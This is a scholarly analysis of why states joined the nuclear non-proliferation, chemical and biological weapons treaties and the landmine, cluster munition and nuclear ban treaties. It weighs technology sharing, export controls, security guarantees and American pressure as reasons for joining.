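The effect of a defence promise is large, but it mostly reflects alliances such as NATO that existed before the treaty. It provides little evidence about the weaker assurances that the UN Security Council gave non-aligned states. The Rio Pact is also an exception, since its members had an American guarantee and still ratified more slowly. Verdier has no ready explanation for this. The Treaty of Tlatelolco may have made the global treaty less urgent for Latin American governments because it already gave them a regional ban on nuclear weapons.

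Verdier's aid variable combines general American economic and military aid, and he has no measure of nuclear assistance, so the tiny effect he finds does not show that access failed to bring states into the treaty. The estimated effect also becomes positive only after he removes a measure of democracy from the model. He leaves out the disarmament promise, explaining that he does not try to account for all of the treaty's politics.

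Verdier attributes the slow pace of accession from 1977 to 1991 to a quarrel among exporters. The Nuclear Suppliers Group did not meet for 13 years, so states outside the treaty could still hope to buy from a less strict seller. Inspections were also too weak to reassure members. This explanation is plausible, but many of the states that found the treaty easy to accept had already joined by 1977, which would have slowed the pace anyway. The faster pace after 1991 also coincided with the end of the Cold War.

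Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar asked in 2004 why some states joined early and others late. They looked at whether a defence pact changes the choice of a state in a dangerous region, and at how industrial development combines with high energy needs. An industrial country that is short of energy has the most to gain from Article IV, but it may also be able to build a bomb. Verdier's figure for income mixes these two effects, so the 35% reduction does not show that rich countries were indifferent to reactors.

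Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2015 that the superpowers colluded to create the treaty, since each was more willing to restrain its own allies if the other did the same. They also argued that some states joined only after explicit threats or offers. Their account explains why Washington and Moscow presented identical drafts during the Cold War, but it understates the role of exporters that had no nuclear weapons.

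### Reactors as leverage

*The smiling Buddha effect* (O'Mahoney 2020) uses declassified documents to study Italy, South Korea and Japan, which all ratified the treaty within about two years of India's nuclear test in May 1974. In 1969 President Richard Nixon had forbidden American officials to pressure other countries over the treaty. Henry Kissinger had secretly told Japan that Washington did not want it to ratify, because he hoped to keep China unsure of Japan's intentions. After the Indian test, Kissinger reversed this advice, and American officials let Italy and Japan believe that their supply of nuclear fuel depended on ratification.

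Canada was blunter, making uranium for Italy and reactors for South Korea conditional on ratification. Many scholars credit American pressure for South Korea's 1975 decision to ratify, but O'Mahoney finds that the Canadian threat caused it. In Japan, which ratified in June 1976, a renewed American promise of defence also helped quiet opponents in the ruling party, so the effects of the fuel threat and the security guarantee are hard to separate.

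These cases seem to conflict with other research. Swango, whose work O'Mahoney summarises, found no shared understanding among the treaty's negotiators that they were trading nuclear assistance for non-proliferation promises. Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that joining the treaty either had no effect on whether a state received civilian nuclear technology or made a co-operation agreement less likely. O'Mahoney presents his cases as a challenge to Fuhrmann's result, but both could be right. When a threat to cut off trade succeeds, trade continues as before. Japan ratified and went on buying fuel, so a dataset of nuclear agreements would not show that it gained anything by joining.

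Most developing countries, unlike Italy, Japan and South Korea, did not already depend on foreign suppliers, and Indonesia is a more useful case for understanding them. It showed little interest in the treaty for most of the 1970s, until it began to plan nuclear power stations. In August 1978 its research minister, B. J. Habibie, told parliament that it was time to ratify because this would open talks on foreign aid, especially for nuclear technology. Indonesia joined the following year, though it has still not built a nuclear power station. Gibbons (2019), in *Supply to Deny*, uses such cases to argue that offers of nuclear technology were an effective way to persuade states to join, especially after 1974, when most major suppliers began to require membership of non-proliferation agreements. Her cases show that officials connected reactors with ratification, but not how many governments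 would have stayed out without the offer.

Nuclear supplies lose their value as an inducement when states can buy from a less demanding seller. Egypt also joined the treaty partly to obtain Western nuclear technology. It has since refused the Additional Protocol, but Russia is building its power station at El Dabaa anyway. Gibbons (2021) sees little evidence that Russia or China presses its customers to accept the strictest inspections.

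*The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (Gibbons, 2022) treats nuclear supply as one of several American methods of getting states to support the treaty. In *Beyond Nonproliferation Hegemony*, Shaw (2022) lists these methods as routine diplomacy, requests between national leaders, rewards such as nuclear assistance, and coercion. Gibbons expects them to work best on states that already depend heavily on the US-led order, and she compares Japan, Indonesia, Egypt and Cuba. Cuba joined in 2002, after the American official John Bolton had accused it of developing biological weapons while Washington was threatening Iraq. Shaw thinks fear apparently brought Cuba in, whereas security theory would have predicted the opposite. North Korea left the treaty under similar threats. Four cases are too few to establish how often threats succeed, particularly when Cuba and North Korea made opposite choices.

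### Confidence in the other members

Kaplow (2022), in *Membership*, doubts that American pressure explains the pattern, because that explanation fits poorly with how membership changed over time. He argues that governments joined when the treaty appeared to be working, since no government wants to give up the bomb while a rival secretly builds one. He judges how effective the regime looked by its number of members, the strength of its inspections, the enforcement of its rules and its members' past co-operation. He studies Australia's and Switzerland's decisions in their archives, then tests the argument on membership data. His conclusion contradicts a common assumption in research on international organisations that stricter rules drive states away.

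Verdier's results support part of this argument. Fewer states joined while inspections and enforcement were weak, but Verdier found no sign that a growing number of members attracted others. Kaplow's measure combines the four signs, so it is difficult to tell which of them matters. Moreover, Australia and Switzerland were rich countries with the industry to attempt a bomb. A government that feared no nuclear neighbour would have had less reason to study the quality of inspections.

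Confidence in other members may also affect whether states comply after they join. Kaplow's earlier working paper, *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions*, assumes that each member will keep its promises only if it expects a certain proportion of the others to keep theirs. Members base their first estimate on the treaty's inspections and revise it when somebody cheats. To use invented figures, a state that needs 70% compliance and at first expects 90% will keep its promises after a few violations, but it will cheat too if its estimate drops to 60%. Kaplow finds strong support for this pattern in data on violations of the nuclear regime. Violations are rare, though, and states' behaviour inside a treaty can differ from their decision to join it.

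If membership did not restrain anyone, states would give up very little by joining and would hardly need compensation. Few members have had bomb programmes, but this doesn't show that the treaty restrained them, because states that never wanted the bomb were the most likely to join. In 2016, Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to remove this bias by accounting for states' preferences about treaties, and found that members were still less likely than non-members to pursue nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* gives their two reasons. The treaty provides information about other states, which gives states more to lose by cheating, and domestic politics also encourages compliance. Their estimates of states' preferences may be wrong, however, since a government's private interest in a bomb leaves few public traces.

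### Could technical help spread the bomb?

The IAEA's technical co-operation programme provides training, experts and equipment, mainly to developing countries. Most of its work is in fields such as medicine, farming and water, but some projects involve uranium and nuclear fuel. In a 2014 analysis of projects since 1972, Robert Brown and Kaplow found that countries that received some kinds of this help, notably with the nuclear fuel cycle, were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. They favour the explanation that such projects build skills a country can use for both civilian and military purposes.

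One objection is that ambition could cause the aid, since a government already considering a bomb has an obvious reason to request help with uranium. Another is that few countries have pursued nuclear weapons since 1972, so a handful of cases can have a large effect on the estimate. Nicholas Miller argued in 2017 that nuclear power programmes rarely lead to the bomb. They make a secret weapons project easier to detect, and they make sanctions more painful because the country comes to depend on foreign fuel. His argument applies less well to a small training project, which creates hardly any such dependence.

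Gibbons objects that studies of this kind overlook the states that joined the treaty to qualify for help. Those states accepted inspections and would face greater consequences for any later attempt to build a bomb. This is a good defence of reactor exports that required membership, but a weaker one of the IAEA programme. The programme helps the agency's members whether or not they belong to the NPT, so it gives them no reason to join, however useful the help is. India and Pakistan, which are both outside the treaty, have received its assistance.

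### The 1995 campaign

American officials expected trouble over making the treaty permanent long before the decision came due in 1995. Onderco's book *Networked Nonproliferation* (2021) quotes an American paper of February 1967, which predicted that other countries would probably object to an unlimited treaty that set no date for halting the arms race. The paper presented regular review conferences as the answer. At the 1990 review conference, Mexico led a group of states that wanted a ban on nuclear tests before any extension, and the dispute helped prevent the conference from agreeing on a document.

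Most experts thought the treaty was unlikely to be extended permanently. The United States responded with a campaign that Linda Gallini, an official who took part, called the most extraordinary she had seen in her career. By her account, American diplomats made thousands of formal approaches and identified every decision maker who had a role in the outcome. The State Department's small office for the Pacific islands arranged flights and prepaid hotels so that island leaders could come to New York to vote. Thomas Graham, an American negotiator, travelled from capital to capital, partly because many ambassadors at the UN could otherwise decide for themselves how to vote.

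During the lobbying, the nuclear powers also offered concessions, such as a date for the test ban. Craig, Amadae and colleagues (2024), in *Roundtable Review 15-35*, discuss Gibbons's account of how Washington overcame the non-aligned opposition. Indonesia wanted an American commitment to the test ban, but American diplomats split the Non-Aligned Movement by persuading South Africa not to support this demand. Miller, one of the reviewers, thinks Gibbons still understates how much coercion the Americans used.

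The treaty required only a majority of its members to approve an extension, so the United States could collect votes from states with little at stake, such as the Pacific islands, and then use the concessions to make the result tolerable to Indonesia, Egypt and others. This account is a guess, because the members adopted the extension without a vote. Nobody recorded which governments would have opposed it, so we can't compare their positions with what each received. The concessions required little of the nuclear powers, but their value in May 1995 depended on whether governments expected the nuclear powers to keep them, and it was reasonable to believe the promise of a test ban treaty by the end of 1996.

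### Does slow disarmament make states resist stricter rules?

Many diplomats and scholars believe that states reject tougher inspections and export rules because the nuclear powers have not disarmed. Grotto (2010), in *Why Do States That Oppose Nuclear Proliferation Resist New Nonproliferation Obligations?*, calls this view close to a consensus and traces it to an argument about norms. A government may oppose a new obligation because of what accepting it would symbolise, even if it does not fear a nuclear attack. Grotto compares this with explanations based on security and economic interests, and concludes that some progress on disarmament may be necessary to win over certain countries but will not be enough while their security or economic worries remain.

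This qualifies the common view but does not refute it. Scheinman (2021) goes further in *Crossing the Nonproliferation-Disarmament Divide*, calling the evidence linking disarmament steps to particular non-proliferation outcomes "thin". One difficulty is that diplomats have good reason to cite disarmament whatever their real motive.

The record of the Additional Protocol also suggests that the promise to disarm had a limited effect. By October 2021, 137 states had concluded a protocol, although Article VI had produced no general agreement to disarm. The holdouts included Argentina, Belarus, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Venezuela. Belarus is an ally of Russia, and Saudi Arabia has long relied on American protection, so slow disarmament is unlikely to be the main reason either held out. It is a more plausible reason for Brazil and Egypt, but Brazil also has enrichment technology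 to protect, and Egypt has a nuclear-armed neighbour, Israel, outside the treaty. However, many governments accepted the protocol while the United States and Russia were reducing their arsenals, so their behaviour then is a poor guide to what they would accept while arsenals are growing.

In Craig and colleagues' discussion, Tom Sauer says Gibbons contradicts herself by arguing that the regime flourished without much disarmament and then recommending more disarmament to save it. Gibbons replies that the United States did not need progress on disarmament to achieve its past goals, but that this may change as its power declines. Miller asks why it should change. Gibbons's argument would be convincing if American pressure had been hiding existing resentment, which weaker pressure would then reveal. Nobody has yet observed this happening on a large scale.

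In 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, largely out of frustration with the nuclear powers' record. None of the nuclear-armed states joined, and the first Trump administration told the ban treaty's members that they had made a strategic error and should withdraw. Shaw cites Gibbons's observation that many NPT members now find that treaty less fair than they once did. Studies of environmental and human rights agreements also suggest that governments follow rules more consistently when they think the process and terms are fair.

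The dissatisfied states have nonetheless stayed in the NPT. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal, and it did so to build a bomb. Leaving would mean losing access to most nuclear suppliers and alarming the neighbours, so unfairness has to harm a state severely before its government leaves over it. Refusing an additional obligation has much milder consequences, so if broken promises matter, their effects should appear mainly when the nuclear powers ask for something new.

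### Credibility, benefits and security

In the joining condition, p × B + S − C > O, security (S) has the strongest statistical support. Defence promises and rivalries have large measured effects, and Kaplow's work suggests that governments also care whether other members will obey the rules. The condition should therefore discount security as well as benefits:

p × B + q × S − C > O

Here q is the chance that the other members keep their promises of restraint. With the earlier invented values (B = 10, S = 3, C = 5, O = 4), a state that fully trusts the others joins if p is above 60%. If it thinks there is only a 50% chance that they will comply, p must be above 75%. Strict inspections can make a treaty more attractive even if they raise C, as long as they raise q enough.

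Most of the evidence on benefits (B) is about denying them. Italy and South Korea risked losing supplies they already wanted, and Indonesia needed membership to open talks. Such threats lower O, the value of staying out. In the same example, a threat that cuts O from 4 to 2 reduces the credibility the state requires from 60% to 40% without increasing what it receives. These threats depend on the main exporters acting together, and they have little force against a country with no reactors and no plans to build any.

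We know least about p, the chance that the leading states deliver what they promise. None of these studies measures how much technology or disarmament a government expected when it ratified. Fuhrmann's finding suggests that membership alone brought little extra nuclear trade, but a government in 1970 could not have known that, and by the time it found out, it had joined a treaty that was hard to leave.

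## What happened when technology sharing met export controls in the chemical and biological weapons treaties?

The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention each ban a whole class of weapon for every member. The nuclear treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons, so complaints about access to technology are mixed up with a larger complaint about that privilege. In the chemical and biological treaties, the remaining dispute is over who may buy the ingredients and equipment, most of which have ordinary uses in farming, medicine and industry. The same exporting countries coordinate their controls on goods relevant to both treaties, and largely the same governments object. But the chemical treaty has inspectors and nearly every state as a member, while members of the biological treaty are still arguing about whether to have inspectors.

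### Trade and protection in the chemical treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997. Members with stockpiles had to destroy them under international supervision, and in July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the weapons that members had declared. The Non-Aligned Movement welcomed this in its October 2025 statement and noted "with satisfaction" that the treaty operates effectively, but it said nothing similar about the NPT.

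Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) gives members the right to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of chemicals, equipment and technical information for peaceful purposes. The NPT's Article IV makes much the same promise, but the CWC adds two more specific duties. Members may not maintain among themselves restrictions on peaceful chemical trade that are incompatible with the treaty, even if those restrictions come from another international agreement. They must also review their existing trade rules to make them consistent with the treaty.

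Under Article X of the Chemical Weapons Convention, members promise to help one another. A member may request assistance if it believes that someone has used chemical weapons against it, that someone has used riot control agents such as tear gas against it as a method of warfare, or that another state's banned activities threaten it. The head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's agency in The Hague, must start an investigation within 24 hours. An Executive Council of 41 elected states then decides by simple majority whether to send further help. No state has a veto, unlike in the UN Security Council, which handles the equivalent promise to NPT members.

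Article X of the Chemical Weapons Convention offers victims help such as protective suits, detectors and medical treatment, but no member promises to defend them. Each member chooses whether to pay into a fund, agree in advance to supply something, or declare what it could offer. Article X does not seem to be much of a deterrent. The Australia Group (2026), a club of exporting states, cites three successive OPCW reports that confirmed the use of riot control agents against Ukraine on the battlefield.

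### Sharing out the inspections

The CWC ranks chemicals in three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers nerve agents and other chemicals with almost no civilian use, Schedule 2 covers weapons ingredients that industry uses in modest amounts, and Schedule 3 covers chemicals such as phosgene that industry makes in bulk. Governments declare plants that handle more than set quantities, and OPCW inspectors visit them. A fourth and much larger group of plants, which make other organic chemicals, is also open to inspection because some of them could switch to making weapons agents.

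Inspectors select plants in Schedule 3 and the fourth group partly at random, but must give weight to equitable geographical distribution. Each year, a country can receive at most three such inspections plus 5% of the number of plants it has declared in these two groups, or 20 inspections if that is lower.

| Plants declared | Maximum inspections a year | Share of the plants |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 20% |
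| 100 | 8 | 8% |
| 340 | 20 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2% |

The limit therefore protects large chemical industries more than small ones. Many developing members also had only a few plants in the fourth group, and the OPCW's early selection method made each of those plants much more likely to be visited than a plant in Germany or the United States. The agency revised the method in 2008. Members still disagree about where to focus inspections. Western governments have wanted more visits to the fourth group because flexible, multi-purpose plants are spreading, while China and many non-aligned states want inspectors to concentrate on the scheduled chemicals, which pose the greatest danger.

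These arguments are about proportions, since the CWC exempts no member's industry from inspection. Under the NPT, by contrast, the nuclear powers decide which of their own sites to open to inspectors. The US Congress weakened the CWC's equal treatment of members in 1998, when it allowed the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

### The Australia Group

In 1984 UN investigators found that Iraq was using mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran. Iraq had bought some of the ingredients through ordinary legal trade, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023). Several governments responded with export controls, but their lists differed, so a buyer refused in one country could try another. In 1985 Australia brought these governments together to compare lists, and they became known as the Australia Group. The group now has 42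 member countries plus the European Union, and its controls cover germs, toxins and laboratory equipment as well as chemicals.

Like the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group is not based on a treaty. Members agree on common lists, and an exporter needs a licence from its own government to sell anything on them. Each government decides whether to grant the licence. If it refuses, it tells the other members, who are expected to consult it before approving the same sale. According to NTI's *Australia Group (AG)*, one of the members' stated considerations is that controls should not impede normal trade for legitimate purposes. Members publish the lists, but generally not the refusals or the reasons for them.

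These controls apply to CWC members as well as outsiders. A factory in Iran or Cuba can declare everything, admit inspectors and still fail to get the equipment it ordered. Many developing states think this breaks Article XI, which forbids restrictions between members that are incompatible with the treaty. They also believe the exporters broke a promise. In August 1992, as the negotiations were ending, Australia's ambassador told the other delegations that the Australia Group would review its controls, with the aim of removing them for members in full compliance. Australia had unusual influence then because its draft had made it possible to finish the treaty that year, as *Chemical Weapons Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* recounts. The controls stayed, and in 1997 the US Senate approved the treaty only on condition that the president certify it did not require the United States to weaken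 its export controls.

Australia Group members reply that the Chemical Weapons Convention itself requires export controls. The group points out that Article I forbids members to help anyone acquire chemical weapons, and that Article VI obliges them to ensure that toxic chemicals are transferred only for permitted purposes. In 2001 its members added that licensing lets legitimate trade grow "unhampered by proliferation fears", provided that governments apply it without discrimination. Australia's ambassador to the OPCW, Gregory French, made a similar case during a debate on Article XI, calling such controls a cornerstone of international rules (*Statement by H.E. Dr Gregory French*).

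The main disagreement is over whether membership and inspections are enough to show that a buyer is honest. Syria is the best evidence that they are not. It joined the CWC in 2013 under threat of American air strikes and declared a stockpile, but in May 2026 the OPCW reported a significant discovery of undeclared munitions, chemicals and equipment from the former government's programme. Still, Syria was an exceptional case, and its cheating is a poor reason to refuse fermenters to a country with a clean record. The developing states' strongest complaint is that a buyer who never learns why an exporter refused a sale can neither correct the problem nor show that the refusal was political.

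It is unclear how much trade the controls prevent. *BWC Article X* (2025), which drew on interviews with 48 diplomats and other experts from 26 countries, found broad support for export controls in principle, including among some non-aligned delegations. Several interviewees thought complaints about refused exports were exaggerated, but one described serious obstacles to buying supplies for medical research. Official figures are not enough to settle the question because they leave out sales that companies never attempt for fear of trouble with a powerful government.

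### Biological weapons: a similar promise without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. Its Article X, which borrows from the NPT, gives members the right to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses of biology. Members able to do so must co-operate in developing and applying discoveries, for example to prevent disease, and all members must avoid hampering one another's economic development. The Soviet Union's allies proposed the first version of the article in 1971, and non-aligned states added the duty to help apply discoveries. It caused little controversy at the time.

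The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and no equivalent of the OPCW. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council. The convention's secretariat had three posts from 2006, and members added a fourth in 2022. Compliance is also harder to check than for chemical weapons, because a laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity of germs from a tiny sample, using the same equipment that makes vaccines.

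Without an agreed standard, governments interpret Article X as they like. Richer members tend to read it mainly as a promise not to obstruct trade and research, while many developing countries read it as a duty to help them build a biotechnology industry. In 2011 members agreed to create a database to match offers of help with requests. *BWC Article X* reported that the database held 76 requests and 30 offers, and that none of the experts interviewed could name a partnership that had resulted. The requests were mostly for equipment, technology and training, while the offers tended to be for help implementing the treaty.

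### Why the protocol collapsed

From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations of suspected violations. They also tried to settle the argument about Article X. Non-aligned states wanted a committee to oversee co-operation, but other governments objected to letting it prescribe new measures or judge how well each country was sharing.

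Export controls were even more divisive. Some developing countries asked why the Australia Group should continue if inspectors could check every member. They wanted common rules under the treaty, with a way to challenge export refusals. Exporting countries insisted that each government must decide what it sells. The Arms Control Association reported that China, Cuba, India, Indonesia, Iran, Libya, Mexico, Pakistan and Sri Lanka called for a special panel during this debate. Mexico later joined the Australia Group, in 2013, and India followed in 2018. Both had growing industries to protect and, as members, could help write the control lists.

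On 30 March 2001 the chairman, Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, put forward a 210-page compromise draft of the biological weapons protocol. The next session closed in May with applause and some sense of accomplishment (Rissanen, *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining*, 2001). On 25 July the United States rejected the draft. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk (U.S. State Department, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). He added that the United States could not support the text "even with changes" (Arms Control Association). The Acronym Institute noted that the United States rejected the whole idea of a legally binding protocol.

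The U.S. State Department reported that a senior official also mentioned "multilateral export regimes" alongside biological defence and business secrets when explaining the decision. The dispute over access therefore contributed to the American refusal, but its place in the official explanations suggests that it was not the main reason.

The United States rejected the protocol before anyone had to make a final choice on export controls, and it ruled out every amended version, so no deal on access could have saved the protocol that summer. American critics of the protocol argued that the talks would have failed anyway, because some countries were holding out for trade concessions that would have weakened the treaty. That is possible, since the decision required consensus and not every government had accepted Tóth's text. Under the consensus rule, the US refusal ended the negotiation. Richard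 Guthrie, who reports daily from the treaty's meetings, writes in CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) that several delegations wanted to go on without the United States, but the rule did not allow it.

In August the negotiators could not even agree on a report of their own work (Rissanen 2001, *AHG Stumbles on Its Report*). On the last afternoon of the treaty's review conference in December, the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the members suspended the conference for a year.

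### The working group since 2022

In December 2022 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention created a working group to strengthen the treaty, with 60 days of meetings over four years. The group covers co-operation and verification, among other subjects, and must decide everything by consensus. The members also asked it to design two new bodies, one to support co-operation under Article X and one to review developments in science.

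The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which its Brazilian chairman circulated that October, contains a detailed plan for co-operation. Any treaty member could propose a project, such as training laboratory staff or improving the detection of disease outbreaks. A steering group of 20 states from all regions would choose among the proposals, and no state would take part in discussing its own. All treaty members would then accept or reject the programme as a whole. The secretariat would grow from four staff to seven.

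The money would come from a voluntary fund, for which review conferences would set a target and seek pledges every five years. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), India reminded delegates in August that the discussion had begun with compulsory contributions, and that the shift to voluntary ones was a concession to reach consensus. Some governments objected to giving large donors the right to attend and speak in the steering group, while others feared that donors would stay away without it. The Netherlands wanted the EU to be able to contribute, and said it was unlikely to pay in its own name if the EU could not. The United States opposed accepting money from anyone except member states, and every other government that spoke on the matter disagreed.

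The plan gives Article X its first budget line and office, but the fund has no guaranteed income. CBW Events suggests judging the mechanism by whether it attracts money that would not otherwise have been available, and observes that delegates rarely discussed this. They spent much more time on procedure, including a December 2025 debate over whether all members should meet as a separate advisory group or under an item on the agenda of their annual meeting. CBW Events reported that one delegate criticized the care taken over the name while people were dying of preventable diseases.

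The draft does not meet one of the main demands of the 1990s, a body that could overrule an exporter. Countries such as Cuba and Iran have continued the argument under the heading of "unilateral coercive measures", a UN term for sanctions. In August 2026 delegates agreed on a paragraph about restrictions on transfers, after India and Norway reworded it to refer to understandings from earlier review conferences. Those understandings discourage members from restricting peaceful trade but also call for effective national export controls, so each side can still cite the part that supports its position. A related paragraph remained open.

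Members agree that the 2027 review conference should create another working group on verification, but they disagree on what it should cover. In February 2026 the United States wanted to limit it to Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require their destruction. Many other members resisted, and some wanted to verify Article X too, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). By August a compromise based on the treaty's prohibitions had settled most of the wording, but the United States still questioned whether to mention legally binding measures.

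In 2025 the Non-Aligned Movement went further, calling for peaceful co-operation without restrictions and new negotiations on a legally binding protocol that deals with all the treaty's articles "in a balanced and comprehensive manner". It urged "the State party rejecting negotiations", evidently the United States, to reconsider. Negotiating all the articles together protects developing countries from accepting inspections now in return for technology later, as many feel they did in the nuclear treaty. It also makes agreement harder. Inspectors can look for banned weapons, but they have no standard for verifying Article X because nobody has defined how much technology a rich country must share.

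The working group has made slow progress. Members had provisionally agreed on about half of the draft report by December 2025, 75% by the end of the February session and 93.5% by the end of August. The agreed parts are not binding until members accept the whole text. The last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026.

The remaining disputes only partly follow the divide between rich and poor states. CBW Events attributes the delay to a few delegations. It names Iran and Russia as the two that raised objections in recent sessions, and its daily reports also show the United States standing alone on several points. India, Pakistan, the Philippines and South Africa have all led efforts to find compromises. Some delegates have begun to wonder whether to continue the work under the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. The protocol has no equivalent of Article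 X, so developing countries would lose their main bargaining point if the work moved there.

### Why almost every state joined the chemical treaty

The BWC had 143 members in 2001, when the United States rejected the protocol, 29 years after the treaty opened for signature. The CWC reached about the same number within eight years of opening. The CWC now has 193 members, while the BWC had 184 by 2022, according to CBW Events. Both treaties promise technology sharing, and the Australia Group restricts exports relevant to both, so the CWC's faster growth must have other causes.

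| | Chemical treaty | Biological treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Regular, in every member with relevant plants | None |
| Decisions | By two-thirds majority if consensus fails | By consensus |
| Help after an attack | Elected council decides, no veto | Depends on the UN Security Council |
| Penalty for staying out | Loss of some chemical trade | None |
| Permanent agency | OPCW, with several hundred staff | Secretariat of four |

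The penalty for staying out of the CWC probably mattered, at least for countries that import chemicals. Since 2000, the treaty has barred members from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members and required them to obtain a guarantee about the final use before exporting Schedule 3 chemicals to them. A government that stayed out because it disliked the Australia Group's export controls would therefore still have faced those controls, plus the treaty's own. In the joining condition, the treaty lowered O, the value of staying out. It also raised q, the chance that other members would keep their promises, because inspectors could check compliance.

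For most countries, membership is also a light burden. Only about 80 members have plants that qualify for inspection. The others mainly have to pass a law, set up a national office and send in declarations, and the OPCW helps them do this. In 2003, OPCW members adopted a plan to recruit the remaining countries, and membership rose from about 155 to 175 by the end of 2005. Some of that increase might have happened without the plan, but the biological treaty had no agency that could have run such a campaign.

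China, Cuba, India, Iran and Pakistan had criticised the export controls, but all five had ratified the chemical treaty by the end of 1997, although the exporters had not removed those controls. Some had security reasons to join. Iran had suffered thousands of deaths from Iraqi chemical attacks, and India and Pakistan could each expect the other to accept inspections. None of the four states still outside the treaty stays out mainly because of Article XI, which covers technology sharing. Egypt links its refusal to Israel's nuclear weapons, Israel signed but has not ratified, North Korea probably has a large arsenal, and South Sudan is a new and very poor country.

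The dispute over access has therefore had little visible effect on membership. Its effect on new obligations depends partly on how members make decisions. In June 2018 the CWC's members voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify who was responsible for chemical attacks, over the objections of Russia and Iran. The biological treaty's members decide by consensus, so either country could have blocked such a decision alone.

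## How did other treaties win smaller states over?

The nuclear, chemical and biological treaties all promise technology in return for restraint, so their membership can't show how many states would have joined without the promise. Three other weapons bans are better evidence on this question, because they offer little technology and smaller states led all three. Two agreements outside arms control, on the ozone layer and on sharing virus samples, help show whether offering benefits can win over a reluctant state.

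### Three bans without a technology bargain

Landmines and cluster munitions (bombs, shells or rockets that scatter many small explosives) keep killing civilians long after a war ends. The Mine Ban Treaty, the Convention on Cluster Munitions and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons each ban a weapon for all their members. The membership figures in the table come from Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) and *Cluster Munitions* (2026) and, for the nuclear ban, from Kawasaki's *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます* (2026), a Japanese disarmament campaigner's newsletter.

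| | Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) | Nuclear ban treaty (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading governments | Canada, with Austria, Norway, South Africa and others | Norway, with Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Peru and others | Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa |
| Members in 2026 | 162 | 112, plus 12 that have only signed | 75, plus 25 that have only signed |
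| Armed states outside | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and both Koreas, among others | The same eight, plus Brazil, Türkiye and Ukraine, among others | All nine nuclear-armed states |
| Main duties | Destroy stocks in 4 years, clear mined land in 10 | Destroy stocks in 8 years, clear land in 10 | Never develop, possess, host or use nuclear weapons |
| Help promised | Clearance, care of victims | Clearance, care of victims, their families and communities | Care of victims of nuclear use and testing, cleaning up contaminated land |

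Smaller states got the Mine Ban Treaty by moving negotiations outside the UN's disarmament bodies. In the mid-1990s governments were discussing mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty that now hosts the talks on autonomous weapons. The CCW works by consensus, and the states that relied on mines accepted only modest limits. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts that Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed a conference of 50 states in October 1996 by inviting governments back to Ottawa in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty. Campaigners worked with a coalition of small and middle powers, and 122 countries signed in December 1997.

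The final negotiations, in Oslo, could settle disputes by a two-thirds vote. The United States wanted an exception for the Korean peninsula, where it argued that it still needed mines (Abramson, 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). The other governments refused and kept the ban free of exceptions, and the United States, the strongest military power, never joined.

Norway used the same method after the CCW failed to agree on a ban on cluster munitions in 2006. For nuclear weapons, smaller states used the UN General Assembly, where a majority could open negotiations even though the United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against them. All nine nuclear-armed states and most of the allies under American protection stayed away. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) lists the NATO countries, South Korea, Australia and Japan as still outside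 the treaty. Although 122 states voted for the text in 2017, only 75 had become full members by September 2026. Egypt, for example, voted in favour but has not signed.

These numbers show that many smaller states will join a ban without a promise of technology, at least when they have to give up little. Anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions have no civilian use, so banning them threatened no peaceful industry. Members of the nuclear ban had already given up nuclear weapons under the NPT, and the new treaty does not require them to accept the IAEA's Additional Protocol. Its preamble repeats the NPT's phrase about an "inalienable right" to civilian nuclear energy but does not oblige anyone to supply anything. The treaty's members mainly gained rules they had written themselves.

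Governments with more to lose behaved differently. Brazil helped to lead the nuclear ban but has stayed out of the cluster munitions treaty, and its companies have made and exported such weapons. Brazil also argues that one of the treaty's exemptions unfairly favours countries with advanced arms industries. The exemption covers weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each one weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and can destroy and deactivate itself. India spent decades rejecting the NPT as discriminatory, yet it has also refused the nuclear ban, which forbids nuclear weapons to everyone. The ban's equal rules met one of India's stated objections but did not change its rivalry with China and Pakistan.

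### Help with clearance and victims

The bans do offer one kind of access. Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have a right to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and information for carrying out the treaty, and those "in a position to do so" must help with clearing mines and caring for victims. The wording is close to that of the NPT and the biological treaty, but this promise does not conflict with the ban, because sharing a mine detector doesn't help anybody make a mine.

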